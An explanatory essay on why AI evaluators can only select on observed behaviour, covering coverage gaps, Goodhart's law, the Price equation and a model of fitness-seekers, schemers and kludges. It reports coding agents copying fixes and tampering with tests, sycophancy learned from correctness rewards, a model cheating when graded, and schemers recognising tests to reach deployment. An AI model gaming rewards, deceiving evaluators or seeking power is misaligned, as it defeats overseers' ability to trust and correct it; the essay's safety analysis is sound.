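# Why evaluators can only select on what they can observe: measurement coverage and the behaviours that escape tests

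## Filters, tests and what they observe

AI developers reward some answers during training and penalise others, keep one saved version of a model and drop the rest, and decide whether to release the finished system to the public. Each of these choices is based on a measurement. A filter is any step that uses a measurement to keep, strengthen or discard a model or a behaviour. No measurement covers everything a model does, so some behaviour can pass every filter without anyone having looked at it. This matters because companies and governments base release decisions partly on test results, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

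### How a language model is trained, and where the filters act

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant, so developers refine it in post-training, partly by showing it examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward may be based on human preferences or on something a computer can check, such as whether a program runs. Finally, developers connect the model to tools,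 memory and a user interface. A model that uses such tools to pursue a goal over many steps is an agent, and the software around it is its scaffold.

The reward is the filter that acts most often, because it applies to each attempt. It depends only on what the developer feeds into the scoring rule, which is often the final answer without the steps the model took to reach it.

Choosing between checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training, is coarser. Bengio and colleagues describe developers alternating between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. At this point developers mostly compare average scores on benchmarks, which are standardised sets of test tasks, and a habit that shows up once in 10,000 attempts barely changes an average.

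The release decision can draw on the widest evidence, including evaluations of dangerous capabilities and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weak points. It is a single verdict on a whole model, but the people who make it can take account of what they failed to find out. A reward function can't do this, because it only returns a number for what it measured. In 2025, for example, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

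The observation channel is everything the evaluator sees of a model in a test. It may include outputs, scores, logs of the model's actions, or activations (the intermediate numbers that the network computes). Each filter has its own channel. For example, a log that the developer stores but never uses to compute the reward is outside the reward's channel, even if a human could learn a lot from reading it.

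### A coding assistant and its score

Take a coding assistant in reinforcement learning. It receives a software project and a bug report, works through the files and hands back a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code. A suite of automatic tests then runs on the patched project. A second language model, the rating model, reads the patch and grades it between 0 and 1 against a short list of criteria. Suppose the developer computes:

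reward = 0.8 × (test result) + 0.2 × (rating)

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) sets out the two forms a test result usually takes. If a patch passes k of K tests, the pass rate is k/K, while the all-or-nothing score is 1 when k = K and 0 otherwise. A patch that passes nine of ten tests gets 0.9 under the first and 0 under the second. According to *CodeLift* (2026), the pass rate is a poor guide to quality, even though it looks more informative, because one hard test or a hundred trivial ones may cover the same function, and many of the trivial ones may have passed before the assistant changed the code.

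If two patches pass every test and each receives a rating of 0.7, both score 0.94. The score is the same whether the assistant traced the bug and repaired it or found the project's own later fix on the internet and copied it.

| Property of the work | Do the tests register it? | Does a rating model that reads only the patch? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results on the tested inputs | Yes | Partly |
| Older functions still work | Where a test exists | Rarely |
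| Readability, unneeded edits | No | If the criteria mention them |
| Honesty about shortcuts | No | Only if the shortcut shows in the patch |
| Conduct over a long task | No | No |

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) counts shortcuts, including copied fixes, in the attempts of one of the team's own models on training tasks of this sort. Judged by the tests, the model solved 59.99% of the tasks overall, but 72.34% in the 4.32% of attempts where it retrieved an existing solution. Most of the other shortcuts, such as tampering with the test machinery, were associated with lower pass rates, and the correlation for retrieval is weak (0.054), so these figures do not prove that training on tests alone causes cheating. They do show that copied solutions could pass the tests. After the team screened its tasks for quality and began monitoring the whole record of the model's actions, the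 rate of tasks solved by such hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three versions of a standard coding benchmark.

Tests can also miss poor readability, which is a less striking omission but probably a more common one. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an agent's working code still needed significant human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Tests also miss unneeded edits, almost by definition. The clean-up procedure in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) finds them by undoing an edit and checking that just as many tests still pass.

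Developers can put some of these properties into the score. In its *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, the KwaiKAT Team (2026) calls passing the tests "necessary but not sufficient". When selecting attempts to train on, the team also grades how well the model follows the project's conventions, how small the patch is, how good the model's own checks are, and honesty. The right-hand columns of the table describe one score, and a different developer would fill them in differently.

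### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do when it tries and has a good prompt. A disposition is what it tends to do in a given kind of situation. For example, a coding assistant that can disable a failing test might never do so, or might do so whenever the prompt mentions a deadline. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) makes the same distinction, using "propensity" for disposition. It also distinguishes behavioural assessments, which treat the model as a black box and record what it does, from internal assessments, which examine the processes in the network that produce the behaviour. Together, the two distinctions give four kinds of assessment, and the paper covers only behavioural assessments of propensities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young leave internals aside because they think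 nobody yet understands them well enough to judge safety by them.

Many safety tests are questionnaires that describe a situation to a model in a few lines and ask what it would do, often with a list of answers to choose from. To predict an agent's behaviour from those answers, an evaluator has to assume that they carry over to the same model inside a scaffold, and that behaviour carries over from one real situation to another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mainly challenge the first assumption. An agent receives a long stream of mixed information rather than a short summary, and it has to compose its own actions. It also acts over many steps, with feedback from its surroundings, and the scaffold's memory and planning prompts change how the model processes information.

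In one example, a questionnaire states that a version with more safety training will replace the model tomorrow and that the model could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. A deployed agent would have to infer the situation from a cheerful email about an upgrade, mixed in with others about lunch plans and the fire safety policy.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's evidence is uneven. The most direct is Andriushchenko and colleagues' finding that models which usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out when run as agents. Other results show that tools and planning prompts raise scores on difficult tasks, but these concern capabilities and are only loosely relevant to dispositions. The two call their case preliminary and the question open. They have the same worry about training, because the usual methods for instilling good conduct mostly compare short text answers,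 and what a model learns from them may not carry over when it runs in a scaffold. At the least, asking the coding assistant whether it would tamper with tests measures something different from giving it a difficult bug and write access to the test folder.

### Coverage, and why a property goes unmeasured

The test distribution is the mix of inputs and situations a model is given in testing, and the deployment distribution is the mix it receives in use. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) points out that organisations have limited time and money for testing. The two distributions differ because organisations therefore try a model on only some of the tasks it will be used for, and real tasks tend to be more complex and varied than the test tasks.

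Coverage is the share of important behaviours or situations that a set of tests would reveal, and the coverage gap is the remainder. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar pair of sets, one for the behaviours and capabilities relevant to a context and one for those that evaluation has adequately characterised.

A coverage figure can't be interpreted without knowing the list or distribution it refers to. Suppose a company lists ten ways its coding assistant could do damage, and its tests would reveal six of them, so they cover 60% of the list. If the situations that bring out the other four make up 2% of real sessions, the same tests cover 98% of sessions. If one of those four is deleting a customer's database, neither percentage is much help in estimating the harm to expect.

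Tests sometimes miss a property because nobody looked for it. The coding assistant's logs record every command, and anyone who read them would spot the copied fix, but the score never used the logs. Such gaps are partly due to habit. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks. It found that 170 test only for known risks that their makers had defined in advance, and just 72 state explicitly which risks they cover.

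In other cases, the test never creates the situation in which the behaviour would appear. If every task contains a real bug, the assistant never sees a bug report that calls for no change to the code. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) therefore measures how often an agent leaves the code alone ("abstention") separately from how often it solves problems.

In other cases, evaluators can see the behaviour but can't judge it. The Qwen Team writes that on long projects the specification barely constrains the details, no preset tests can cover the result, and building a faithful checker is still an open problem. This calls for a different remedy from the other cases. Reading existing logs mostly takes attention, and engineers can build a missing situation, but collecting more examples of a result doesn't help when no one can judge it.

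### Validity and Goodhart's law

Validity, which people often confuse with coverage, is whether a test measures what its name says. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of code changes that AI agents intended to speed up software, found that for 17 of 28 accepted changes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code. Such tests may be a decent check that nothing broke, but they are not valid tests of a speed-up, and adding more like them would provide no evidence of one.

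A test can also be valid but too narrow. The EvalPlus project, which *CodeMidas* (2026) cites, exposed incorrect programs that existing test suites had passed by expanding those suites. The original tests measured correctness, but on too few inputs.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. This happens only when something is optimizing for the measure. Tests stand in for what the user wants, and according to the Qwen Team, a model in training learns to exploit the places where the two differ, which widens the gap. A pass rate that tracked quality fairly well among programmers with no reason to game it may stop doing so after a model has been trained against it for a long time.

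These problems are distinct. If nobody trained or chose a model on the score, the speed test would still pass the slow code, and the thin test suite would still miss the same inputs. Only the problem that Goodhart's law describes would disappear. In practice the problems make each other worse, because training or selection on the score can lead a model to the wrong programs that a thin suite accepts.

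### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use a broader term, "evaluation gap", to mean that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) expresses a gap of this kind as deployment performance minus benchmark performance. A model that handles 90% of benchmark cases correctly and 70% of real ones has a gap of −20 percentage points.

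Bengio and colleagues attribute the gap to several limits of testing. Many benchmarks do not measure the capability they are meant to measure, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the answer by a shortcut. Some models' training data included the test questions, which inflates their scores. No one can foresee every way a system might fail. Models that score well may also behave badly with real users. In one study they cite, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice.

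The evaluation gap is thus wider than the coverage gap, since leaked questions or an invalid test can open it even for behaviour the tests were built to examine. A coverage gap can go unnoticed for years if users never create the untested situation, or if the model behaves well when they do. The warm models had both gaps. Their benchmark scores were similar to those of their more reliable counterparts, so a developer choosing by those scores would have had little reason to prefer one to the other.

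## The argument that selection acts only through what is measured

Choosing between the warm models and their more reliable counterparts by benchmark score is one case of a general argument about filters. The argument has four premises:

1. A filter's decision is a function of its observations.
2. A trait therefore affects selection only through its effect on those observations.
3. Some traits that matter show only where nobody observes.
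4. Nothing else settles those traits.

The conclusion is that a model which passed the filter is as likely to have one of these traits as a candidate picked at random.

The last premise is the weak one, because a model's starting point, its training data and luck all help determine traits that nobody measures. Without that premise, the argument still supports the narrower claim that a filter gives no protection against a trait that does not affect its observations.

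### The Price equation for a filter

George Price published the underlying mathematics in *Selection and Covariance* (1970), a paper on how gene frequencies change under natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) lists later uses as different as vaccine escape and the spread of human culture. The algebra doesn't depend on genes, so it applies to AI models too.

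Suppose a developer has many candidate models. Let m be what the developer observes of a candidate, such as a test score, and let z be 1 if the candidate has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The filter gives each candidate a weight w(m), which in a pass-or-fail test is its chance of passing. If E stands for the average over all candidates, the share with the trait before the filter is E[z]. Afterwards each candidate counts in proportion to its weight, so the share is E[w(m)z] / E[w(m)]. Subtracting the old share from the new one gives:

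change in average z = Cov(w(m), z) / E[w(m)]

Cov is the covariance, E[w(m)z] − E[w(m)]E[z]. It is positive if candidates with the trait tend to get higher weights and negative if they tend to get lower ones. Since w depends on nothing except m, all candidates with the same score get the same weight. We can therefore replace each candidate's z by the average among candidates with its score, E[z | m], without changing the covariance:

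change in average z = Cov(w(m), E[z | m]) / E[w(m)]

If the trait is equally common at every score, E[z | m] is a constant. The covariance of anything with a constant is zero, so the average of z does not change. Selection can therefore change that average only if the observation carries information about z. Such information is not enough on its own. A test report might reveal the trait plainly, but the trait's share would still stay the same if the developer's rule gave that part of the report no weight.

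Take 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 carry an unwanted trait.

| Who passes | Carriers left | Others left | Share with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of both kinds | 40 | 360 | 10% |
| Half the carriers, all the others | 50 | 900 | 5.3% |
| 60% of carriers, 40% of others | 60 | 360 | 14.3% |

In the bottom row, the average weight is 0.42 and the covariance is 0.06 − 0.42 × 0.1 = 0.018. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives 0.043, which is the rise from 10% to 14.3%. This row could apply to a coding assistant that copies fixes from the internet, if copying helps it pass the tests.

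The figures are expected values. If 200 of the 1,000 models pass at random, 20 of them will be carriers on average, but the number will often be off by about four. A developer who releases a single model has a 10% chance of releasing a carrier.

Small differences in pass rates compound when a filter is applied repeatedly, because each round multiplies the odds of the trait by the ratio of the two pass rates. Suppose carriers pass 40.4% of the time and others 40%, and the developer refills the pool after each round with copies of the survivors. After 500 rounds, carriers would make up about 94% of the pool. This matters more for training, where the reward is applied at every step, than for a release decision.

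### A trait can go along with a score without causing it

When evaluators simply accept or reject a model, the premise that their decision is a function of observations is true almost by definition. If a manager blocks a release on a hunch because the model seemed evasive in conversation, that impression is an observation and belongs in m. Tossing a coin to choose between two equally good checkpoints makes the outcome partly random, but the toss is unrelated to the trait, so the expected share stays the same.

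*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) bases its model of selection on the same idea. It represents every procedure by a single quantity, how often an action is rewarded in a given situation, regardless of who evaluates the agent or why. If an automated scorer checks only whether an agent completed its task, completing the task is rewarded in every situation, including those where a human judge would have objected. The paper also applies the idea after release, when a customer gives the next job to the instance of a model that completed the last one. Selection can therefore continue in deployment, based on the customer's impression.

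The second premise, that a trait affects selection only through its *effect* on observations, needs correcting. A trait with no effect on m can't change the verdict on a given model, but its share among the survivors can still change. The formula requires only that the trait and the observation be correlated, which they may be because they share a cause.

Soubki and colleagues build this case in a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer has a hidden quality, which alone determines how likely it is to earn a reward, and may also have a trait that doesn't affect the reward. They vary the correlation between the trait and quality. During training, the trait becomes more common when the correlation is positive and rarer when it is negative. The trait cannot spread if no answer has it.

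They also trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts contained a hint from a user, and only correct answers earned a reward, whether or not they agreed with the hint. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the training run. The researchers measured sycophancy by how far a wrong hint pulled the model's answer towards it. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. In the 10% and 25% runs, and in a comparison run without hints, the effect stayed near zero. With four options, as in the paper's example, following the hint earns more reward than guessing only if the hint is right more than 25% of the time.

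The covariances that Soubki and colleagues calculated matched the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.033. A close match is expected, because the equation is an accounting identity. Their weight is the ratio of an answer's probability after a training step to its probability before it, so computing it requires the next checkpoint. They say that the equation explains changes after the fact and does not forecast them. Their more informative result is that rewarding only correctness produced a strong habit of deferring to users.

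The same group tracked 15 features inside another model, using a tool that breaks the network's activations into simpler parts. Features that correlated with reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated with failure became less active. Most of the change happened in the first three to five of 20 training steps, while the share of correct answers kept rising for longer. The reward depended only on the answers, so selection on outputs can also shift internal properties that nobody scores.

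Economists had already found a related effect in pay. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If putting more effort into one task makes it harder to work on another, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The best bonus is then smaller than it would be if the measured task were the only one, and in some cases a fixed wage with no bonus works best. One of their examples is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and neglects their curiosity and creative thinking.

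Holmström and Milgrom describe a worker responding to an incentive rather than a filter choosing among candidates, but the formula also covers their result. If time spent on measured work leaves less time for unmeasured work, unmeasured effort tends to fall as the score rises, so selecting for the score reduces it. Employers who reward one task can therefore worsen performance on another that they don't measure. The argument's conclusion that selection is neutral applies only to traits unrelated to everything observed, and there may be fewer of these than traits that nobody set out to test.

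### Behaviour that no test can bring out

The third premise is that some important traits show only where nobody observes. An everyday example is the coding assistant that never receives a bug report calling for no change. Other gaps can't be filled with more work. The most important is how an AI would behave if it had a real chance of taking power from the people who run it. Developers can stage imitations but can't safely create the real situation, and a capable model may be able to tell the difference. Other situations are harmless but can't be tested because they will arise only after the world has changed in ways no one can reproduce.

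Traits may also be specific to a setting. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests whether models care about what their graders reward and limits its findings to the coding tasks it used. It notes that a chat model may be most aware of what earns a reward in conversation, and a coding model when writing code.

However, the word "only" makes the premise hard to satisfy. If a model that would misuse power also lies slightly more often in ordinary conversation, an evaluator could in principle select against the tendency to misuse power by selecting against the lying. The premise is very plausible for some traits, but an evaluator can't establish it for a particular trait just by noting that no test targets that trait.

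### What else settles an unmeasured trait

The formula used so far assumes that candidates keep their traits while the filter acts. Price's full equation has another term for changes in the candidates themselves. If Δz is the change in a candidate's trait, then:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / E[w] + E[w Δz] / E[w]

The left-hand term is selection and the right-hand term is transmission. In the 1,000-model example, suppose that models with and without the trait pass equally often, but further training then gives the trait to one in 20 of those without it. The trait's share rises from 10% to 14.5%, although selection contributed nothing. So "nothing else settles those traits" does not follow from the other premises.

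Reinforcement learning complicates matters further, because how much it strengthens a behaviour depends on how common the behaviour already is. A toy model by Geodesic, an AI safety research group, shows how this works. A model chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same high reward while the third earns less. Each action i has a score θᵢ, and its probability pᵢ is proportional to e raised to the power θᵢ. A training step changes the score by:

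change in θᵢ = η × pᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward)

Here η is the learning rate and rᵢ is the action's reward. Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and starting probabilities of 30%, 10% and 60%, so the average reward is 0.4. With η = 1, the logit of the more common good action rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and that of the rarer one rises by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. After one step their probabilities are about 38% and 11%, and the ratio between them has risen from 3 to about 3.4.

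A filter that weighted each action by its reward alone would have left that ratio at 3. Geodesic proves that in this model, with small enough steps, the ratio between two equally good actions keeps rising throughout training. A difference that doesn't affect the reward can therefore grow. Geodesic's example is a model that can complete coding tasks while feeling either happy or distressed. If the code is equally good either way, the state more common at the start may take over.

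Luck can have the same effect, because real training estimates each update from a limited number of attempts. When Geodesic simulated this with the two good actions starting level, some runs ended up with one and some with the other, depending on which came up more often early on. Averaged over many runs, neither action has an advantage, as the original argument concludes, but a developer usually releases the product of one run.

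In a further version, Geodesic replaces actions with patterns of thought. A good pattern and a bad one do equally well on the training tasks, but the bad one fails elsewhere. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two had identical performance curves throughout training, but only the run that started with more of the good pattern behaved well outside training. The resulting models were observationally equivalent, meaning that they differed somewhere but gave the same results on every test that was run. Geodesic stresses that toy models do not prove the same happens in large language models.

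*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested language models in a game where they could use a familiar key or switch to a hammer. When the switch made up one in 23 decisions in the models' training text, the models learned to switch in nine of ten runs that used small groups of attempts. When it was rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened their existing habit instead. In one run, however, the probability of switching under one rule rose by 93 percentage points even though the model never tried the hammer under that rule during training. Learning had carried over from other rules, which is another way a trait can change without being observed.

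### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applies this reasoning to the motivations of AI systems. The resulting behavioural selection model centres on a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Mallen developed the graph from one that Buck Shlegeris drew.

The model's basic unit is a cognitive pattern, any computation inside an AI that influences its actions. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions based on a prediction that they will bring about a particular outcome. Mallen uses this description to predict behaviour and does not claim that a network contains separate parts corresponding to motives. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces leads training to strengthen it.

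For a coding agent scored like the one in the previous section, the graph runs from the agent's actions through its reward to the influence the pattern will have once the developer deploys the model. That influence has further consequences, such as long-term power. To see how strongly training favours a motivation, we find its goal on the graph and ask whether an AI pursuing that goal would cause itself to be selected.

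How strongly training reinforces a motivation depends on what the agent is able to do, so checking whether the goal leads to reward is not enough. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its reward. If it edits the file, the reward used in training doesn't change, so the motivation is not reinforced. If the easiest way to get a high number is to pass the tests, the agent passes them, which raises the real reward and reinforces the same motivation.

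According to the model, three families of motivation can fit training equally well:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that closely causes selection. An AI that wants reward for its own sake is the main example.
- Schemers want something that selection would help them get, such as power in the long run. They perform well in training in order to reach deployment.
- Kludges are patchworks of narrower motives and habits, such as passing whatever tests are present and flattering the rating model, which together produce high reward in the situations that came up in training.

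A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge could all submit the same patch and get the same score, but they may behave differently after release. Mallen expects fitness-seekers to keep following nearby incentives, which makes them somewhat easier to control. Schemers would probably try to gain power, since power is useful for almost any long-term goal. A kludge's behaviour would depend on its parts, and many kludges would act much as they did in training.

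The families are difficult to tell apart even in a well-studied case. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on badly flawed tasks. It cheated when it was being graded, but behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere. If it was told in the prompt that it would be graded, and a grader was clearly visible, it also did harmful things that it normally refused to do. This looks like a kludge, with a motive tied to graded tasks. But an AI that wanted reward and saw no chance of any in ordinary conversation might behave the same way.

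Developers also select among models through the tests they run between rounds of training. One such test convincingly offers the model a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that only wants reward will accept and reveal its motivation, while a schemer that wants to reach deployment has reason to decline. If the schemer recognises the test, testing will remove its competitors but not the schemer. Developer testing can also favour the intended motivation, and which effect is stronger depends on how well the developer can detect schemers.

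### Accuracy and range of feedback

The three families don't include the motivation that developers intend, because real rewards contain mistakes. If a test is wrong, an agent that wants to do what the user asked will fail it, and the reward will go to an agent that wants to pass tests. This is a problem of feedback accuracy, which means not rewarding behaviour that the developer doesn't want.

Feedback range is the breadth of situations in which the developer gives feedback. Broader training rules out more motivations, because each new situation is another chance for a model with a bad motivation to behave differently from one with the intended motivation. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it not to.

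Inaccurate feedback and narrow feedback need different remedies. A better scoring rule could stop rewarding copied fixes, but it would not help with a situation that no task contains. In the formula, inaccurate feedback gives observed behaviour the wrong weights, while narrow feedback leaves some behaviour out of m. With perfectly accurate feedback, the intended motivation would fit training as well as the other three families, but no better. Only a situation in which their behaviour differs could separate them.

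*What Failure Looks Like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes what could happen if feedback stayed inaccurate across a whole society. Christiano argues that machine learning makes people much better at achieving goals they can measure, and helps less with goals they can't. It is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. As such systems take over more decisions, the measurable substitutes gradually replace the things people cared about. People may see the figures improve for years while this happens, because the systems are doing what they were rewarded for, not hiding a trait from a test. The essay also describes systems that seek influence and behave well during training, which is closer to the problem of range.

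### How motivations spread during reinforcement learning

The behavioural selection model gives reasons to think training favours a motivation, but it doesn't show how quickly a motivation would spread or which one would prevail. Researchers have begun to study these questions quantitatively. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, asks when reinforcement learning should produce a model that habitually thinks about how to get reward. Training need not produce this habit, because a model could, in the extreme case, memorise a good action for every training task and never represent reward.

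The post's toy model divides attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. The outcome depends mainly on three quantities. The skill gap is how much better the reward-seeking attempts do at the start. Learnability is how fast each kind of attempt improves with practice. Transfer is how much learning on one task carries over to others. On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage and the task-specific skills don't catch up too quickly, or if both start equal and reward-seeking improves much faster.

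Adding tasks can favour reward-seeking over task-specific tricks. A trick for one coding problem may be useless on the next, while working out what the grader rewards could help on both. If reward-seeking transfers better, it takes over given enough different tasks, even if it was rare at first. The rarer it was, the more tasks this requires, and the relationship is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Simulations with more varied tasks gave similar results.

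This complicates the advice to widen the range of feedback. More varied training rules out motivations that fail in the new situations, but it may also favour a general strategy of finding out what earns reward. If it does, widening the range would replace many harmless kludges with reward-seekers.

However, the prediction depends heavily on the post's assumptions. The post assumes that reasoning about reward usually helps and that it transfers at least as well as specific skills, which already assumes much of the conclusion. It also treats reward-seeking as a single quantity and assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't improve the reward-seeking attempts, which its author considers unrealistic. One reader objected that the model doesn't account for the extra reasoning that reward-seeking requires. If reward-seeking works only by drawing on task-specific skill, training might do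 better to improve that skill directly.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij with co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper checks the framework on several training set-ups. The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

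Evidence on whether ordinary training produces reward-seekers is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* took checkpoints from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run and used invented documents to teach each one that its grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as its users, preferred something else. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and found no such effect. A single failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks need not always make models favour the grader.

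### Written principles, reflection and counting

The most practical objection is that developers do much more than select. They choose the text a model learns from, write examples of good conduct, and train models on documents about the character they should have. These methods can give a model a trait it never showed before, without any filter favouring that trait first. Their effects belong to the transmission term in Price's equation, so they count directly against the premise that nothing besides selection determines unmeasured traits.

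Some of these methods still contain a filter. In an interview quoted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Amanda Askell of Anthropic describes how the company trains Claude's character. Staff write down the traits they want, and the model generates questions relevant to those traits, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the traits. Although the written traits are the criterion, the model ranks only visible answers, so the ranking can't separate two ways of thinking that lead to the same answers.

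The written principle may still help, because it can make the intended motivation more familiar to the model before reinforcement learning starts. Geodesic's toy model suggests that this head start could matter a great deal. Training on good conduct can also carry over to new situations, as OpenAI found when it rewarded a set of beneficial traits. It is less clear how far developers can rely on this. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, urges humility about predicting the results of interventions aimed at motivations, because researchers often fail to distinguish a change in a model's actions from a change in its motives. Developers also have to rely on observation to check whether a model has adopted a principle, so the same limits on what can be measured apply to that check.

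Another objection is that the behavioural selection model leaves out reflection. A capable AI might think about its own goals, notice that they conflict, and revise them. It might also pick up ideas from other AIs or from notes that earlier instances left in a shared memory. Much of what people want likewise comes from culture rather than natural selection. Mallen accepts the objection and thinks reflection could be the main cause of AI motivations. Mallen also thinks today's systems tend to lose coherence over very long tasks, so the behavioural selection model should be more useful in the near term. If reflection becomes important, an AI's motives could change after pre-release testing ends.

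We can't judge how likely a schemer is by counting possible schemers unless we also have a view of what neural networks tend to learn. Almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, so there are far more possible schemers than possible fitness-seekers, and some people conclude that a model which fits its training perfectly is probably a schemer. But suppose that 1,000 different goals would each produce a schemer, and that training arrives at each with a probability of one in a million. Their combined probability is 0.1%. If training arrives at one particular kludge with a probability of 1%, that kludge is ten times as likely as all the schemers together.

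The result in that example depends entirely on the invented probabilities, and nobody knows the real ones. Mallen lists several considerations that might bear on them. Networks may be more likely to learn a single general motive because it takes fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones, which would favour schemers and fitness-seekers. They may also be more likely to learn whatever is fastest, which would favour kludges, since a habit needs no reasoning about distant goals. Text written by people could make the intended motivation more likely from the start. Good behaviour in training can't distinguish between motivations that fit training equally well, for the same reason that a test which both kinds of model pass equally often leaves the share of carriers at 10%.

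## When selecting on visible behaviour also changes untested behaviour

Tests that both kinds of model pass equally often may be unusual. A model that is honest about its own code is probably more honest about other things too, so a developer who selects for honesty about code also gets some honesty elsewhere. If most traits are correlated in this way, selection affects much more behaviour than the tests measure, and the coverage gap matters less than the argument implies.

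### Correlated traits

A correlated trait changes under selection because it tends to occur with the trait that the filter measures. Charles Darwin warned that breeders who select for one peculiarity will almost certainly modify others by accident. Soubki and colleagues give the example of Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist who began breeding silver foxes in 1959 and selected only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails and shorter snouts.

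Whether this helps an AI developer depends on which traits go together. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate models would misuse power if they had a real chance, and the developer tries to screen them out by rejecting every model that lies in ordinary conversation. If 80 of these potential misusers and 90 of the other 900 models lie, then 20 potential misusers and 810 others get through, and the share of potential misusers falls from 10% to 2.4%. But if the potential misusers are careful and only five of them lie, 95 get through with the same 810 others, and the share rises slightly, to 10.5%. In both cases, the developer sees only that it removed some models that lied.

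Bundling can close the coverage gap only if the behaviour developers reward goes with good conduct elsewhere, and not with, say, skill at pleasing graders. That link must also hold in situations nobody tested.

Soubki and colleagues give another animal example, in which the link breaks. Female long-tailed widowbirds prefer males with long tails, which are normally a sign of fitness. In an experiment published in 1982, Malte Andersson cut the tail feathers of some males and glued them onto others. The males with lengthened tails mated more successfully, although Andersson found no evidence that tail length affected how long a male held his territory. Because Andersson had chosen which males got long tails, the females were selecting by a sign that was no longer connected to the males' condition.

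### Equally accurate models that fail differently

Image classifiers provided early evidence that selection on a score can leave important traits undetermined. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. These models may behave very differently on other data.

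The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. On held-out photographs, the 50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to differ from the training data. On heavily pixelated copies of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did almost nothing to predict which models would be most accurate on the pixelated ones. The effect varied with the type of damage, and changes in brightness produced a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

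D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data contain a misleading clue. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any accurate model trained on those pictures would tend to use the ink, so retraining would reproduce the defect. With underspecification, each retrained model may have a different defect.

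The same thing happened when the team made ten versions of a model that detects eye disease caused by diabetes, again changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. Performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of the versions estimated risk about equally well on four familiar camera types but differed clearly on the new one. A hospital that compared them only on the familiar types would have had no reason to prefer either.

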